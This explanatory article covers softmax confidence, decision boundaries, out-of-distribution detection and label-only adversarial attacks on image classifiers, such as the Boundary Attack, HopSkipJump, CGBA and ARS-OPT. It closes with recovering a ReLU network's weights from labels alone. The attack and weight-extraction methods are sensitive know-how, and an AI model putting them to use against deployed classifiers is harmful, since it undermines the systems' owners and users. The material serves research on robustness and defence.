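Some researchers still use confidence as a substitute for distance. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) examines attacks on counterfactuals, which are altered records that show a person what would have changed a model's decision. The researchers sorted income records into five bands by confidence to test whether records near the boundary were easier to attack. For one method of generating counterfactuals, the AUROC was 0.509 in the lowest band and 0.494 in the highest, with no steady trend between them. The researchers interpret this as a slight fall in attack success with distance, but every figure is close to chance. The bands also represent distance only if confidence rises with distance at a similar rate for all records.

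### Is distance proportional to the largest logit?

*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, published in February 2026, makes a stronger claim: that an input's distance to the boundary is proportional to its largest logit. The paper is about conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels chosen so that the set contains the right one with, say, 95% probability. Its method adjusts these sets with a quantity called negative free energy, which at a temperature of 1 is

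ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The log-sum-exp of the logits is at least the largest logit and exceeds it by at most ln K, where K is the number of classes. If the largest logit measured distance to the boundary, the log-sum-exp would approximately measure it too.

The claim that the largest logit measures distance to the boundary can't hold in general, because adding the same number to every logit changes the largest one without moving any boundary. The paper defines the boundary as the place where two logits are equal, which depends only on their difference.

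The number added to every logit can vary between inputs, so the largest logit can fall as distance from the boundary grows. For example, if an input is a single number x and the logits are x and −x, the boundary is at x = 0 and the largest logit is |x|, which is the distance from the boundary. Subtracting 2|x| from both logits changes the largest logit to −|x| but leaves every label and confidence score the same. Cross-entropy loss also stays the same because it depends only on the softmax outputs.

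Ordinary training gives the claim some support. For each example, gradient descent changes the last-layer weights of class i in proportion to pᵢ − yᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These differences sum to zero across the classes, so the updates leave the sum of the classes' weight vectors unchanged, while weight decay shrinks it towards zero. An input's logits therefore tend to sum to nearly zero. If there are two classes and their logits sum to exactly zero, the larger logit is half the logit margin.

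With three classes, a large maximum logit doesn't imply that the input is far from the boundary, even if the logits sum to zero. For example, an input with logits of 5, 5 and −10 is on the boundary between the first two classes. Even with two classes, converting the margin between the logits into a distance requires knowing how quickly that margin changes as the input moves.

The paper credits the proportionality to a 2019 study by Hein and colleagues and illustrates it with a small network trained on two rings of points in a plane. Negative free energy kept rising with distance from the boundary even where confidence had levelled off near 1. The example has only two classes, so it can't show the problem of a close runner-up. The logit margin also keeps growing where confidence saturates, so saturation is no reason to prefer the largest logit over the margin. The method's coverage guarantee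 doesn't depend on the claim about distance.

Kalita and Singh's results also favour the margin, but they tested how well each score detected wrong labels, not how well it measured distance. Across their convolutional networks, the AUROC was 0.874 for the logit margin, 0.804 for the largest logit and 0.784 for free energy. On a dataset of outdoor scenes, it was 0.891 for the margin and only 0.722 for the largest logit. On retinal scans, it was 0.773 for both. Kalita and Singh attribute the weak result for free energy to the new last layers, which left the scale of the logits uncalibrated.

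## Why is confidence often high on unfamiliar inputs?

Softmax confidence reflects how far an input's features are from the decision boundaries, not how much the input resembles the training data. A network trained on handwritten digits has to label a photograph of a shirt as one of the ten digits, and its confidence is high if the shirt's features are far from every boundary.

A label can be uncertain because classes overlap (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the classifier has had too little relevant training data (epistemic uncertainty). A pen stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 is an example of the first, since it could be either digit and training on more digits wouldn't settle which. A picture of clothing given to a digit classifier is an example of the second. Pearce and colleagues, who give both examples, point out that a softmax layer can learn to represent aleatoric uncertainty but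 has no mechanism of its own for epistemic uncertainty. Cross-entropy loss penalises high confidence where training examples with different labels overlap, but it doesn't directly limit confidence where there are no training examples.

Even a perfect classifier can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Panahi and colleagues analysed two Gaussian clouds with centres 2 apart and a variance of 1. On the line through both centres, a point 10 units from the boundary is 9 standard deviations from the nearer centre, so training examples almost never occur there. The correct probability for the nearer class is still 0.999999998, because the other cloud is far less likely to have produced the point. Softmax divides a total of 1 among the known classes, so its output cannot show that an input belongs to none of them.

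### Confidence along a ray

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 along almost every straight line leading out from the origin. Their proof uses the fact that the network's logits are piecewise linear in the input.

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α gives inputs αx that lie along a ray from the origin. If x is an image, it gets brighter as α grows. Each piece is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a piece can't return to it, because the part in between would also have to belong to the piece. There are finitely many pieces, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

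In that last piece, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is a list of weights and aₖ a constant. The gap between the logits of classes k and j is

α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

As α increases, the logit of the class with the largest vₖ·x eventually exceeds every other logit by a gap that grows without limit, so that class's softmax output tends to 1. For example, if there are two classes and the gap is 0.5α − 1, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 4, 0.98 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 20.

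The theorem requires that no two classes have the same list of weights in any piece. Two classes can then tie for the largest vₖ·x only in a negligible share of directions, which is why the result holds for "almost every" ray. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, but it fails in the small example from the first section, where the features are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). These features are zero wherever x₁ and x₂ are both negative, so the confidence there stays constant however far out the input is. In a network with hundreds of features, a direction in which all of them are zero seems much less likely.

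Temperature scaling can't solve the problem, because a gap that grows without limit still does so after being divided by a fixed number. With T = 2, confidence in the example reaches 0.9999 at α = 38 instead of 20. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, since these inputs get high confidence.

Not every classifier behaves this way. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

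fₖ(x) = Σₗ cₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and each of the K classes gets an output near 1/K. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights cₖₗ, and let A be the largest such total. Every output is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

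(1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep every output between 0.09 and 0.11.

### What happens with real images

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because colour values have a maximum, so the ray soon leaves the set of valid images. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their networks' confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They then lowered every value above the maximum to the maximum. On each dataset, confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

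These inputs are valid but very odd. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the colour values end up at full brightness. On more natural images, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence was high but not extreme, averaging 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on SVHN and 0.76 on CIFAR-100.

That difference is large enough to be useful. Recognising unfamiliar inputs is called out-of-distribution detection, and researchers usually measure it by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing would give 50%. Pearce and colleagues found that softmax confidence gets between 75% and 99% across a range of datasets and networks, and that methods designed for the task typically add only 1 to 5 points. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network scored lower, between 69% and 74%, against four other sets of photographs.

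### Evenly spaced classes

Pearce and colleagues give two reasons why confidence works as well as it does for detecting unfamiliar inputs. One is how the classes are arranged in feature space. If the weight vectors of K classes have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1). The angle is 120 degrees with three classes and about 96 with ten. Each class's training features cluster around its own direction, and the gaps between clusters form a large low-confidence region where unfamiliar inputs can fall.

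They proved that this arrangement, which trained networks roughly follow, minimises cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights. The proof assumes that the classes are equally common and that their features form Gaussian clusters centred at equal distances from the origin.

Neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, is the extreme form of the same arrangement. Each class's features gather around a single point, and these points are spread evenly around their common centre. *Hierarchical Neural Collapse Detection Transformer for Class Incremental Object Detection* (2025) gives the same cosine of −1/(K − 1), and notes that the pattern occurs only when the classes have similar numbers of examples. According to *MahaVar* (2026), many kinds of network move towards this pattern well before the collapse is complete. The clusters that Pearce and colleagues plotted were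 clearly separated but had not shrunk to points.

One experiment tested whether the arrangement of last-layer weights matters by training a small network on three classes of MNIST digits. The weights were frozen in various positions, so the earlier layers had to adapt to them. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only two had a high AUROC for distinguishing digits from unfamiliar Fashion-MNIST images: the one with evenly spaced weights and one whose last layer was free to learn. Accuracy on familiar images therefore reveals little about how a network treats unfamiliar ones. The experiment was small, with three runs per arrangement.

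In a numerical example from the same study, three classes have the poorly arranged weights (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). A feature vector of (1, 0) points along the third class's direction and gets a confidence of 0.67. Turning it away from that direction, to (0.9, −0.44), raises the confidence to 0.70, because the first class's logit falls faster than the third's. If the three directions were evenly spaced in the plane, turning a vector away from the nearest one would always lower the confidence.

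### Weaker features

The other reason is that unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker features. A network's filters respond most strongly to the patterns that distinguish its training classes. Unfamiliar images usually contain fewer of these patterns, or unusual combinations of them, so their feature vectors are shorter and less aligned with any class.

Shortening the feature vector lowers the confidence in the same way as raising the temperature. Suppose a ten-class network without offsets gives a familiar image one logit of 9 and nine logits of −1, for a confidence of 0.9996. Halving the feature vector halves every logit and lowers the confidence to 0.94. Halving it again lowers the confidence to 0.58.

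Pearce and colleagues looked for this filtering effect in a network trained on digits shrunk to 9×9 black-and-white pixels. They generated 2²⁷ (about 134 million) random patterns and selected those that the network assigned to each digit with the highest confidence. These patterns were noisy but had recognisable traces of the digits. In a separate test, adding layers kept improving the detection of unfamiliar images after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off.

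This also explains how their results fit with Hein and colleagues' theorem. Multiplying an image by a large number strengthens its features, but replacing it with an image of something else usually weakens them. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the most obvious way to create an outlier is to scale up an example, so plots of such problems make softmax look worse than it is on photographs.

### Where confidence fails

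A classifier may be confident on an unfamiliar image because the image's features lie beyond the training clusters, where confidence is even higher, or because they fall inside a cluster. Pearce and colleagues call the first cause extrapolation and the second feature overlap. In an example of overlap, a network they trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, confidently labelled MNIST digits as boots. No score computed from the last layer's features can separate overlapping images, because the familiar and unfamiliar ones look the same by that stage.

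To compare the two causes, they trained 18-layer ResNets on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar images. A score based on the entropy of the softmax outputs averaged an AUROC of 88.4%. They then modelled the distribution of the training features and scored each image by how likely its features were under that model, which raised the average to 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point gain mainly to extrapolation and the remaining 7.4 points, up to 100%, to feature overlap. The gain also includes cases where overlapping training classes had lowered confidence on familiar images.

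The main source of loss differed between datasets, which the averages don't show. Extrapolation caused more of the loss on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while overlap caused more on the three colour datasets. On CIFAR-10, overlap accounts for 10.7 points (the paper's table lists 0.7, which doesn't match the average it reports). The method also counts as overlap everything that the model of the features misses, so a better model might increase the share attributed to extrapolation.

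Networks pretrained on ImageNet did much better. After further training on a specialised dataset, such as satellite images or flowers, their average AUROC was 99.5% with softmax entropy and 100.0% with the feature model. The datasets in that test were very different from one another, which probably made the task easier.

### Training for low confidence

To reduce this overconfidence, Hein and colleagues fill half of each training batch with noise images and penalise high confidence on them. The stronger version applies adversarial training to confidence instead of labels. An attack first alters each noise image to raise the network's confidence, and the network then trains on the altered image.

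On CIFAR-10, the stronger version reduced average confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10, the minimum for ten classes. It also reduced confidence on SVHN from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. But confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like CIFAR-10's, stayed at 0.76. Training on noise evidently does little to lower confidence on unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs. The theorem also still applies, since scaling noise up by a median factor of 45 produced 99.9% confidence.

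Outlier exposure uses real images from other sources in place of noise. Another option is to add an extra class for "none of these". *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) gives this class a logit that is a positively weighted sum of the squared features. The ordinary logits grow only in proportion to the features, so the extra logit overtakes them once the features are large enough. For example, if an ordinary logit is 5h and the extra one is 0.1h², the extra class has the larger logit once the feature h exceeds 50.

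The comparison uses the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The far-away inputs are random noise multiplied by 10,000. The other columns average results over four unfamiliar image datasets and two kinds of noise, all within the valid range.

| Method | CIFAR-10, far away | CIFAR-10, valid range | CIFAR-100, far away | CIFAR-100, valid range |
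|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 25.9% |

Squaring the features completely fixed the problem of high confidence far from the training data. Within the valid range, it made almost no difference, and an ordinary extra class did about as well. The problem the theorem describes is therefore largely separate from the one that matters for photographs.

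Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, prevents confidence from tending to 1 as an input moves farther away along a ray. It rescales the activations for each input to a fixed spread, so, as Rashid and colleagues point out, the logits after such a layer can't grow without limit. Confidence can still be high, though, and with ten classes it reaches 99.96% when the top logit is 10 above each of the others.

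A Bayesian last layer replaces each weight with a distribution of plausible values and averages the softmax outputs over them. As an input moves away from the training data, the average gap between two logits grows, but so does the gap's standard deviation. With two classes and normally distributed weights, the averaged confidence tends to the probability that the gap is positive. If the average gap is one standard deviation, that limit is 0.84, and at two it is 0.98. Averaging keeps confidence below 1 but doesn't necessarily bring it near one half. Rashid and colleagues note that a later Bayesian correction fixes the far-away case but was not designed for unfamiliar inputs closer to the training data.

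### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Detectors now do well on images that are clearly different from the training classes and badly on close relatives of those classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that are mislabelled and belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray".

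One study tested 21 detectors of unfamiliar images on eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, even the best pairing of detector and network accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones. For the most accurate network, the best detector's error rate was 1.2% on a set of plant photographs, 16.9% on an earlier benchmark called NINCO and 65.0% on the study's new images. Plain softmax confidence did not have the lowest error rate on any of the eight networks. Most of the best detectors measured how far an image's features were from those of the training classes.

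Models that match images with text did somewhat better when they also had names for things outside the 1,000 classes. With names that a language model generated, the lowest error rate was about 51%. With the correct names for the unfamiliar images, it fell to 6%. Feature overlap therefore can't be the main obstacle for these models, because their features separate most of the images once the correct names are included. However, a detector doesn't normally have those names.

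Researchers disagree about whether neural collapse helps detect unfamiliar inputs. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that it makes detectors miss simple unfamiliar patterns because it squeezes the features into a few directions. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) encourages collapse to improve detection, but only in two extra layers with frozen, evenly spaced weights. Detectors that work well on general photographs also may not work as well in narrower fields. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors get worse when all the training images come from a single domain, such as medical scans or industrial inspection.

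Some published gains in detecting unfamiliar images come from recognising a particular dataset. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors using examples of unfamiliar images, then tested them on new images from the same datasets and on a dataset they had left out. For a linear detector fitted to a network's features, AUROC fell from 98.9% in the first test to 91.7% in the second on ImageNet, and from 94.5% to 74.7% on CIFAR-100. The 74.7% was below the 80.8% of a simple score that used no unfamiliar images.

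## How do attacks follow the boundary from labels alone?

An attacker who sees only labels learns most from inputs on a decision boundary. Deep inside a region, the classifier returns the same label after every small change, so the attacker can't tell which direction leads out. From a point on a nearly flat part of the boundary, about half of small random changes land on each side, and the label shows which side each one landed on.

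The difference is extreme in high dimensions, where random changes rarely point towards the boundary. If a CIFAR-10 image is at an l2 distance of 0.1 from a flat boundary, fewer than one in ten million random changes of length 1 would alter its label.

An attacker can reach a boundary in few queries by using binary search. The attacker starts with the original image and any second image with a different label, so a boundary must cross the straight line between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half of the line whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Twenty queries narrow the crossing down to a millionth of the line.

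The first boundary point an attack finds is usually far from the original image, so the altered image looks nothing like the original. A boundary-following attack then moves along the boundary to points closer to the original. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it can start from random noise. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, so it starts from an image that already has that label.

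### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* and describe it as the first effective label-only attack on large image classifiers. It starts from an image that the classifier mislabels and moves towards the original image by a random walk, keeping the label wrong throughout.

Each round begins with a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image unchanged. If the label is still wrong, the attack takes a small step straight towards the original. It keeps the new image if the label remains wrong and otherwise returns to the previous one.

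The attack adjusts both step lengths. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of those steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary probably bends within that distance, so the attack shortens the step. If about half or more do, it lengthens the step. It adjusts the inward step in a similar way. Close to the nearest boundary point, almost any inward step crosses back into the original class, so the inward step shrinks towards zero and the attack stops.

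The Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those found by attacks with full access to the weights. On CIFAR-10, its median squared change corresponds to an l2 distance of about 0.13, the same as DeepFool's and slightly less than the 0.15 of Carlini and Wagner's attack. But it needed about 1.2 million runs of a ResNet-50 per image, while DeepFool needed 7 runs and 37 gradient calculations. Far fewer queries are enough if the attacker doesn't need the smallest possible change. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries produced a picture that clearly looked like a cat but that the network labelled as a Dalmatian.

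Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial services that recognised brands and celebrities, using only the top label. Some of the changes to the images were as small as those for the ImageNet networks, but most were larger and left slightly noticeable noise in some images.

### Why hiding the gradient didn't help

Some early defences made gradients useless to an attacker without moving the boundary much. In defensive distillation, a first network trains with its logits divided by a high temperature T. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's softmax outputs at the same temperature, then runs at T = 1. The inputs to softmax are then T times as large as during training, so confidence saturates and the gradient of the loss almost vanishes.

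This reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but the rate returned to almost 100% when researchers applied the same attacks to the logits instead of the softmax outputs.

Multiplying every logit by T doesn't change any labels, so it doesn't affect a label-only attack. Brendel and colleagues found that a simple gradient attack failed completely on distilled networks, while the Boundary Attack still succeeded. The median distance between the original images and its adversarial images rose from about 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.7 to 1.8 on MNIST. Distillation may therefore have moved the boundaries slightly farther away, but nearly all of the apparent protection came from saturation.

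### HopSkipJump step by step

The Boundary Attack discards every step that leads back into the original class. Chen and colleagues saw this as wasteful, because a failed step also gives information about where the boundary is. Their attack, HopSkipJump, uses both successful and failed steps to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

Let φ be +1 for an input with a wrong label and −1 for one with the original label. At a boundary point x, the attack sends B probes. Each probe moves x by a small length δ in a random direction u_b, where every u_b has length 1. The estimate is

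g = (1/B) Σ_b φ(x + δu_b) u_b

A successful probe adds its direction to the sum, and a failed one adds the opposite direction. If the boundary is flat, every term points at least slightly into the wrong-label region. The parts parallel to the boundary are equally likely to point either way, so they tend to cancel, and the sum is roughly perpendicular to the boundary.

Binary search always stops slightly inside the wrong-label region, so more than half of the probes succeed. To correct for this, the attack subtracts the average of φ over all the probes, written φ̄:

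ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) Σ_b (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b

Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. Binary search along the line to the original finds a boundary point. With the paper's stopping rule for l2 distance, this takes about 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image.
2. The probes give an estimate of the perpendicular. There are 100 in the first round and 100√t in round t.
3. The attack moves from the boundary point along the estimate, deeper into the wrong-label region. It first tries a step as long as the current distance to the original divided by √t, and halves the step until the label is wrong.
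4. Another binary search towards the original returns the attack to the boundary, usually at a closer point.

An example with a straight boundary in two dimensions shows why stepping away from the boundary helps. The original input is at (0, 0), and the label changes where the second coordinate exceeds 1. The nearest boundary point is (0, 1), at a distance of 1, but the first binary search reaches the boundary at (2, 1), about 2.24 from the original input.

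Four diagonal probes around (2, 1) are enough here. The classifier gives the two upper probes the wrong label and the two lower ones the original label. Reversing the directions of the lower two makes all four point upwards, and their sideways parts cancel, so the estimate points straight up.

The first step has length 2.24 and leads to (2, 3.24). The line from there to the original is much steeper than before and crosses the boundary at (0.62, 1), which is 1.18 from the original. With exact estimates, the next two rounds reduce this distance to 1.06 and then 1.02.

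Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on the same images. These are median l2 distances for ResNets:

| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
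| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

In every test, HopSkipJump with 5,000 queries found adversarial images closer to the originals than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000, or nearly as close. Targeted attacks on ImageNet remained hard, and the distance to the original image was still falling after 25,000 queries.

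### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues proved that a simplified version of their method converges. Let r be the cosine of the angle between two directions at the current boundary point: the direction from the original to that point, and the perpendicular to the boundary. If each step is the current distance multiplied by t^(−q), with q between 1/2 and 1, then

0 ≤ 1 − r ≤ c t^(q−1)

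for some constant c. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so r approaches 1 and the line from the original ends up meeting the boundary at a right angle. A point where this happens is a stationary point, because a tiny move along the boundary barely changes the distance to the original.

The nearest boundary point is stationary, but other boundary points can be too. Suppose the original lies between two parallel boundaries, one 1 unit above it and the other 3 units below. An attack that starts below the lower boundary converges to the point directly beneath the original and never finds the closer boundary. Similarly, when Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at essentially two different points, though at similar distances from the original.

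The theorem also leaves out much of the real attack. It assumes that there are two classes, that the attacker knows the true gradient, and that the score gap between the classes is smooth, which it isn't in a ReLU network. The attack's step size corresponds to q = 1/2, just outside the range the theorem covers. A second theorem shows that if the boundary is smooth near x, the average direction of the estimate from labels approaches the true perpendicular as the probes get shorter.

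### Using flatness and curvature

If the boundary is flat, HopSkipJump's zigzag is unnecessary. In the two-dimensional example, an attacker who knows the perpendicular points straight up can search in that direction from the original and find (0, 1) immediately. The GeoDA attack uses this idea, treating the boundary near the image as flat and estimating its perpendicular from labels. SurFree also relies on the geometry of a flat boundary, but it tries different directions without estimating the perpendicular.

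A later attack, CGBA, makes a weaker assumption. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe how it searches along a semicircle whose ends are the original and the current boundary point. The semicircle lies in the plane that contains both points and the estimated perpendicular. If D is the distance between the two ends, a point on the semicircle is at a distance of

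D cos ψ

from the original, where ψ is the angle between the direction to that point and the direction to the current boundary point. The distance is never greater than D, so any new boundary point on the semicircle is at least as close as the old one.

On a flat boundary, one search along the semicircle finds the nearest point. In the example, the semicircle from (0, 0) to (2, 1) passes through (0, 1), because the lines from (0, 1) to the two endpoints meet at a right angle. Starting from (2, 1), the curve runs through the wrong-label side and returns to the original label at (0, 1). A binary search along the curve can locate this crossing. On a curved boundary, the crossing is at a different point, which the search can still find.

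Targeted attacks often have to reach a narrow region with a strongly curved boundary, and a wide semicircle may leave that region and re-enter it. The CGBA-H variant therefore starts closer to the current boundary point. It tries half the angle between that point's direction and the perpendicular, then a quarter and so on, until it finds an image with the target label. It then searches along the straight line from that image towards the original.

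### What work since 2025 adds

Another family of attacks searches over directions from the original image instead of points on the boundary. For a direction θ, let f(θ) be the distance to the first image with the wrong label. The attacker wants the direction with the smallest f. Measuring f takes a binary search, but checking whether a slightly different direction is better takes only one query. The attacker tests the image at the current distance along the new direction. If its label is wrong, the boundary is closer that way. The Sign-OPT attack builds its estimates from such checks.

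Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum to this approach. Their attack, ARS-OPT, makes each new estimate at a point further along the direction of its earlier steps. They compared it with 13 earlier attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. The table lists mean l2 distances for untargeted attacks on two networks, the convolutional Inception-v4 and a Swin Transformer. "Reduced" means that the attack searches a smaller space of directions, typically one that leaves out fine detail.

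| Attack | Search space | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Full | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| GeoDA | Full | 20.1 | 9.7 | 36.9 | 19.1 |
| SurFree | Full | 38.5 | 13.8 | 34.3 | 13.1 |
| Sign-OPT | Full | 48.2 | 8.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| ARS-OPT | Full | 46.6 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| QEBA | Reduced | 16.5 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 7.0 |
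| CGBA-H | Reduced | 15.1 | 4.1 | 29.2 | 7.8 |
| ARS-OPT-S | Reduced | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |

A distance of 10 spread evenly over one of these images changes each colour value by 5 to 7 on a scale of 0 to 255.

GeoDA's flat approximation helped most at the start. With 2,000 queries it was well ahead of HopSkipJump on both networks, but with 10,000 it was only slightly ahead on Inception-v4 and far behind on the Swin Transformer. This could be because the boundary's curvature matters more at close range, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

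Searching a smaller space made more difference than momentum. ARS-OPT-S differs from ARS-OPT only in searching a smaller space, and its distances were roughly half as large at 10,000 queries. Momentum improved on Sign-OPT for the Swin Transformer, but not for Inception-v4 at 10,000 queries. CGBA-H's advantage over HopSkipJump combines the effects of a different search path and a smaller space.

Momentum did better in targeted attacks. With 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT-S reached mean distances of 7.4 and 3.8 on the two networks, the smallest in the comparison, while HopSkipJump reached 19.5 and 12.8.

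Xu and colleagues also prove a faster convergence rate for an idealised version of their method, but the proof assumes that f is convex. Because f depends only on the direction of θ, not its length, it can be convex only if it is constant. If f were convex, f(θ₂ + λθ₁) would be at most the average of f(θ₁) and f(θ₂) for every positive λ. Letting λ shrink to zero gives f(θ₂) ≤ f(θ₁), and swapping the two directions gives the reverse inequality, so the two values are equal. The support for momentum therefore comes from the experiments.

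Attackers can do better still if they don't rely on labels alone and also use a surrogate, a separate model whose weights they have. The attacker takes promising directions from the surrogate's gradient, then checks them against the target's labels. With two surrogates, a version of ARS-OPT reached a distance of 9.9 on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries, closer than HopSkipJump got with 10,000. The gain was especially large on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded within a fixed distance on 19% of images, ARS-OPT on 31%, and the version with two surrogates on 79%.

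Khine and colleagues ran CGBA's semicircular search in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers and back. The attack changes the list, decodes both the old and new versions, and adds the difference between the two decoded images to the original image. After 1,000 queries in an untargeted attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the altered images had a structural similarity of 0.98 to the originals, where 1 means identical. CGBA reached 0.68 and HopSkipJump 0.55. The targeted results are harder to compare because the method sometimes adjusts its starting point by gradient descent on a classification loss, and labels alone don't provide that gradient.

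Other recent work focuses on where to start the attack. Chen and colleagues warned that an arbitrary starting image could trap a targeted attack at a poor stationary point. *GuidedRay* (2026) can use several images of the target class instead of one, without a surrogate model. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) notes that a poor first direction is especially hard to correct with fewer than 100 queries.

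### When the attacker also sees confidence

A score-based attack doesn't need to start at the boundary, because the confidence scores can show which changes to the input lead towards it. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes several such attacks. The ZOO attack measures the effect of each input value separately, which takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for one estimate on a CIFAR-10 image. The simpler Square Attack adds a small block of noise at a random place and keeps it if the scores move in the right direction.

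Attacks that use confidence scores follow the slope of confidence downward, so they can stall where confidence saturates. Brendel and colleagues noted that many robust training methods create plateaus around images, where estimates of the slope from scores fail. A label-only attack avoids the plateau by starting from an input on the other side of the boundary.

Close to the boundary, scores are more useful than labels. In the two-dimensional example, a sideways probe leaves the gap between the two scores unchanged and an upward probe changes it, so two probes are enough to find the perpendicular. The attack by Reza and colleagues first follows the slope of confidence to a good starting point on the boundary, then uses the scores there to estimate the perpendicular. It then searches along a semicircle, as CGBA does.

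### Recovering a network's weights from labels

The shape of the boundary can also reveal the weights of a ReLU network. The boundary bends only where a neuron switches on or off, so an attacker who finds a bend has found where some neuron's input is exactly zero, without observing the neuron.

If the input has three numbers, a neuron in the first layer switches between off and on at a plane. The decision boundary bends along a line where it crosses this plane. Two such lines from different parts of the boundary are usually enough to determine the plane. The neuron's weights are perpendicular to the plane, so the attacker then knows them except for their overall scale and sign.

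The attacker needs the overall sign of a neuron's weights and offset, because it determines on which side of the plane the neuron is active. The attacker can ignore their scale, because doubling them and halving the weights on the neuron's output leaves the network's answers unchanged. Once the first layer is complete, the attacker can calculate what the second layer receives and repeat the process there.

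Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) showed in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* that the queries and computing time needed to extract a network from labels alone need not grow exponentially with its size. They reported recovering 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons, whereas an earlier label-only method had handled at most four neurons. However, the attack cannot find a neuron that does not bend the boundary.

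That demonstration relied on more than labels. Its tests on trained networks used the true weights to locate bends and calculate the boundary's direction, according to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). Carlini and colleagues later added a full label-only attack, but on a small artificial network with specially chosen weights.

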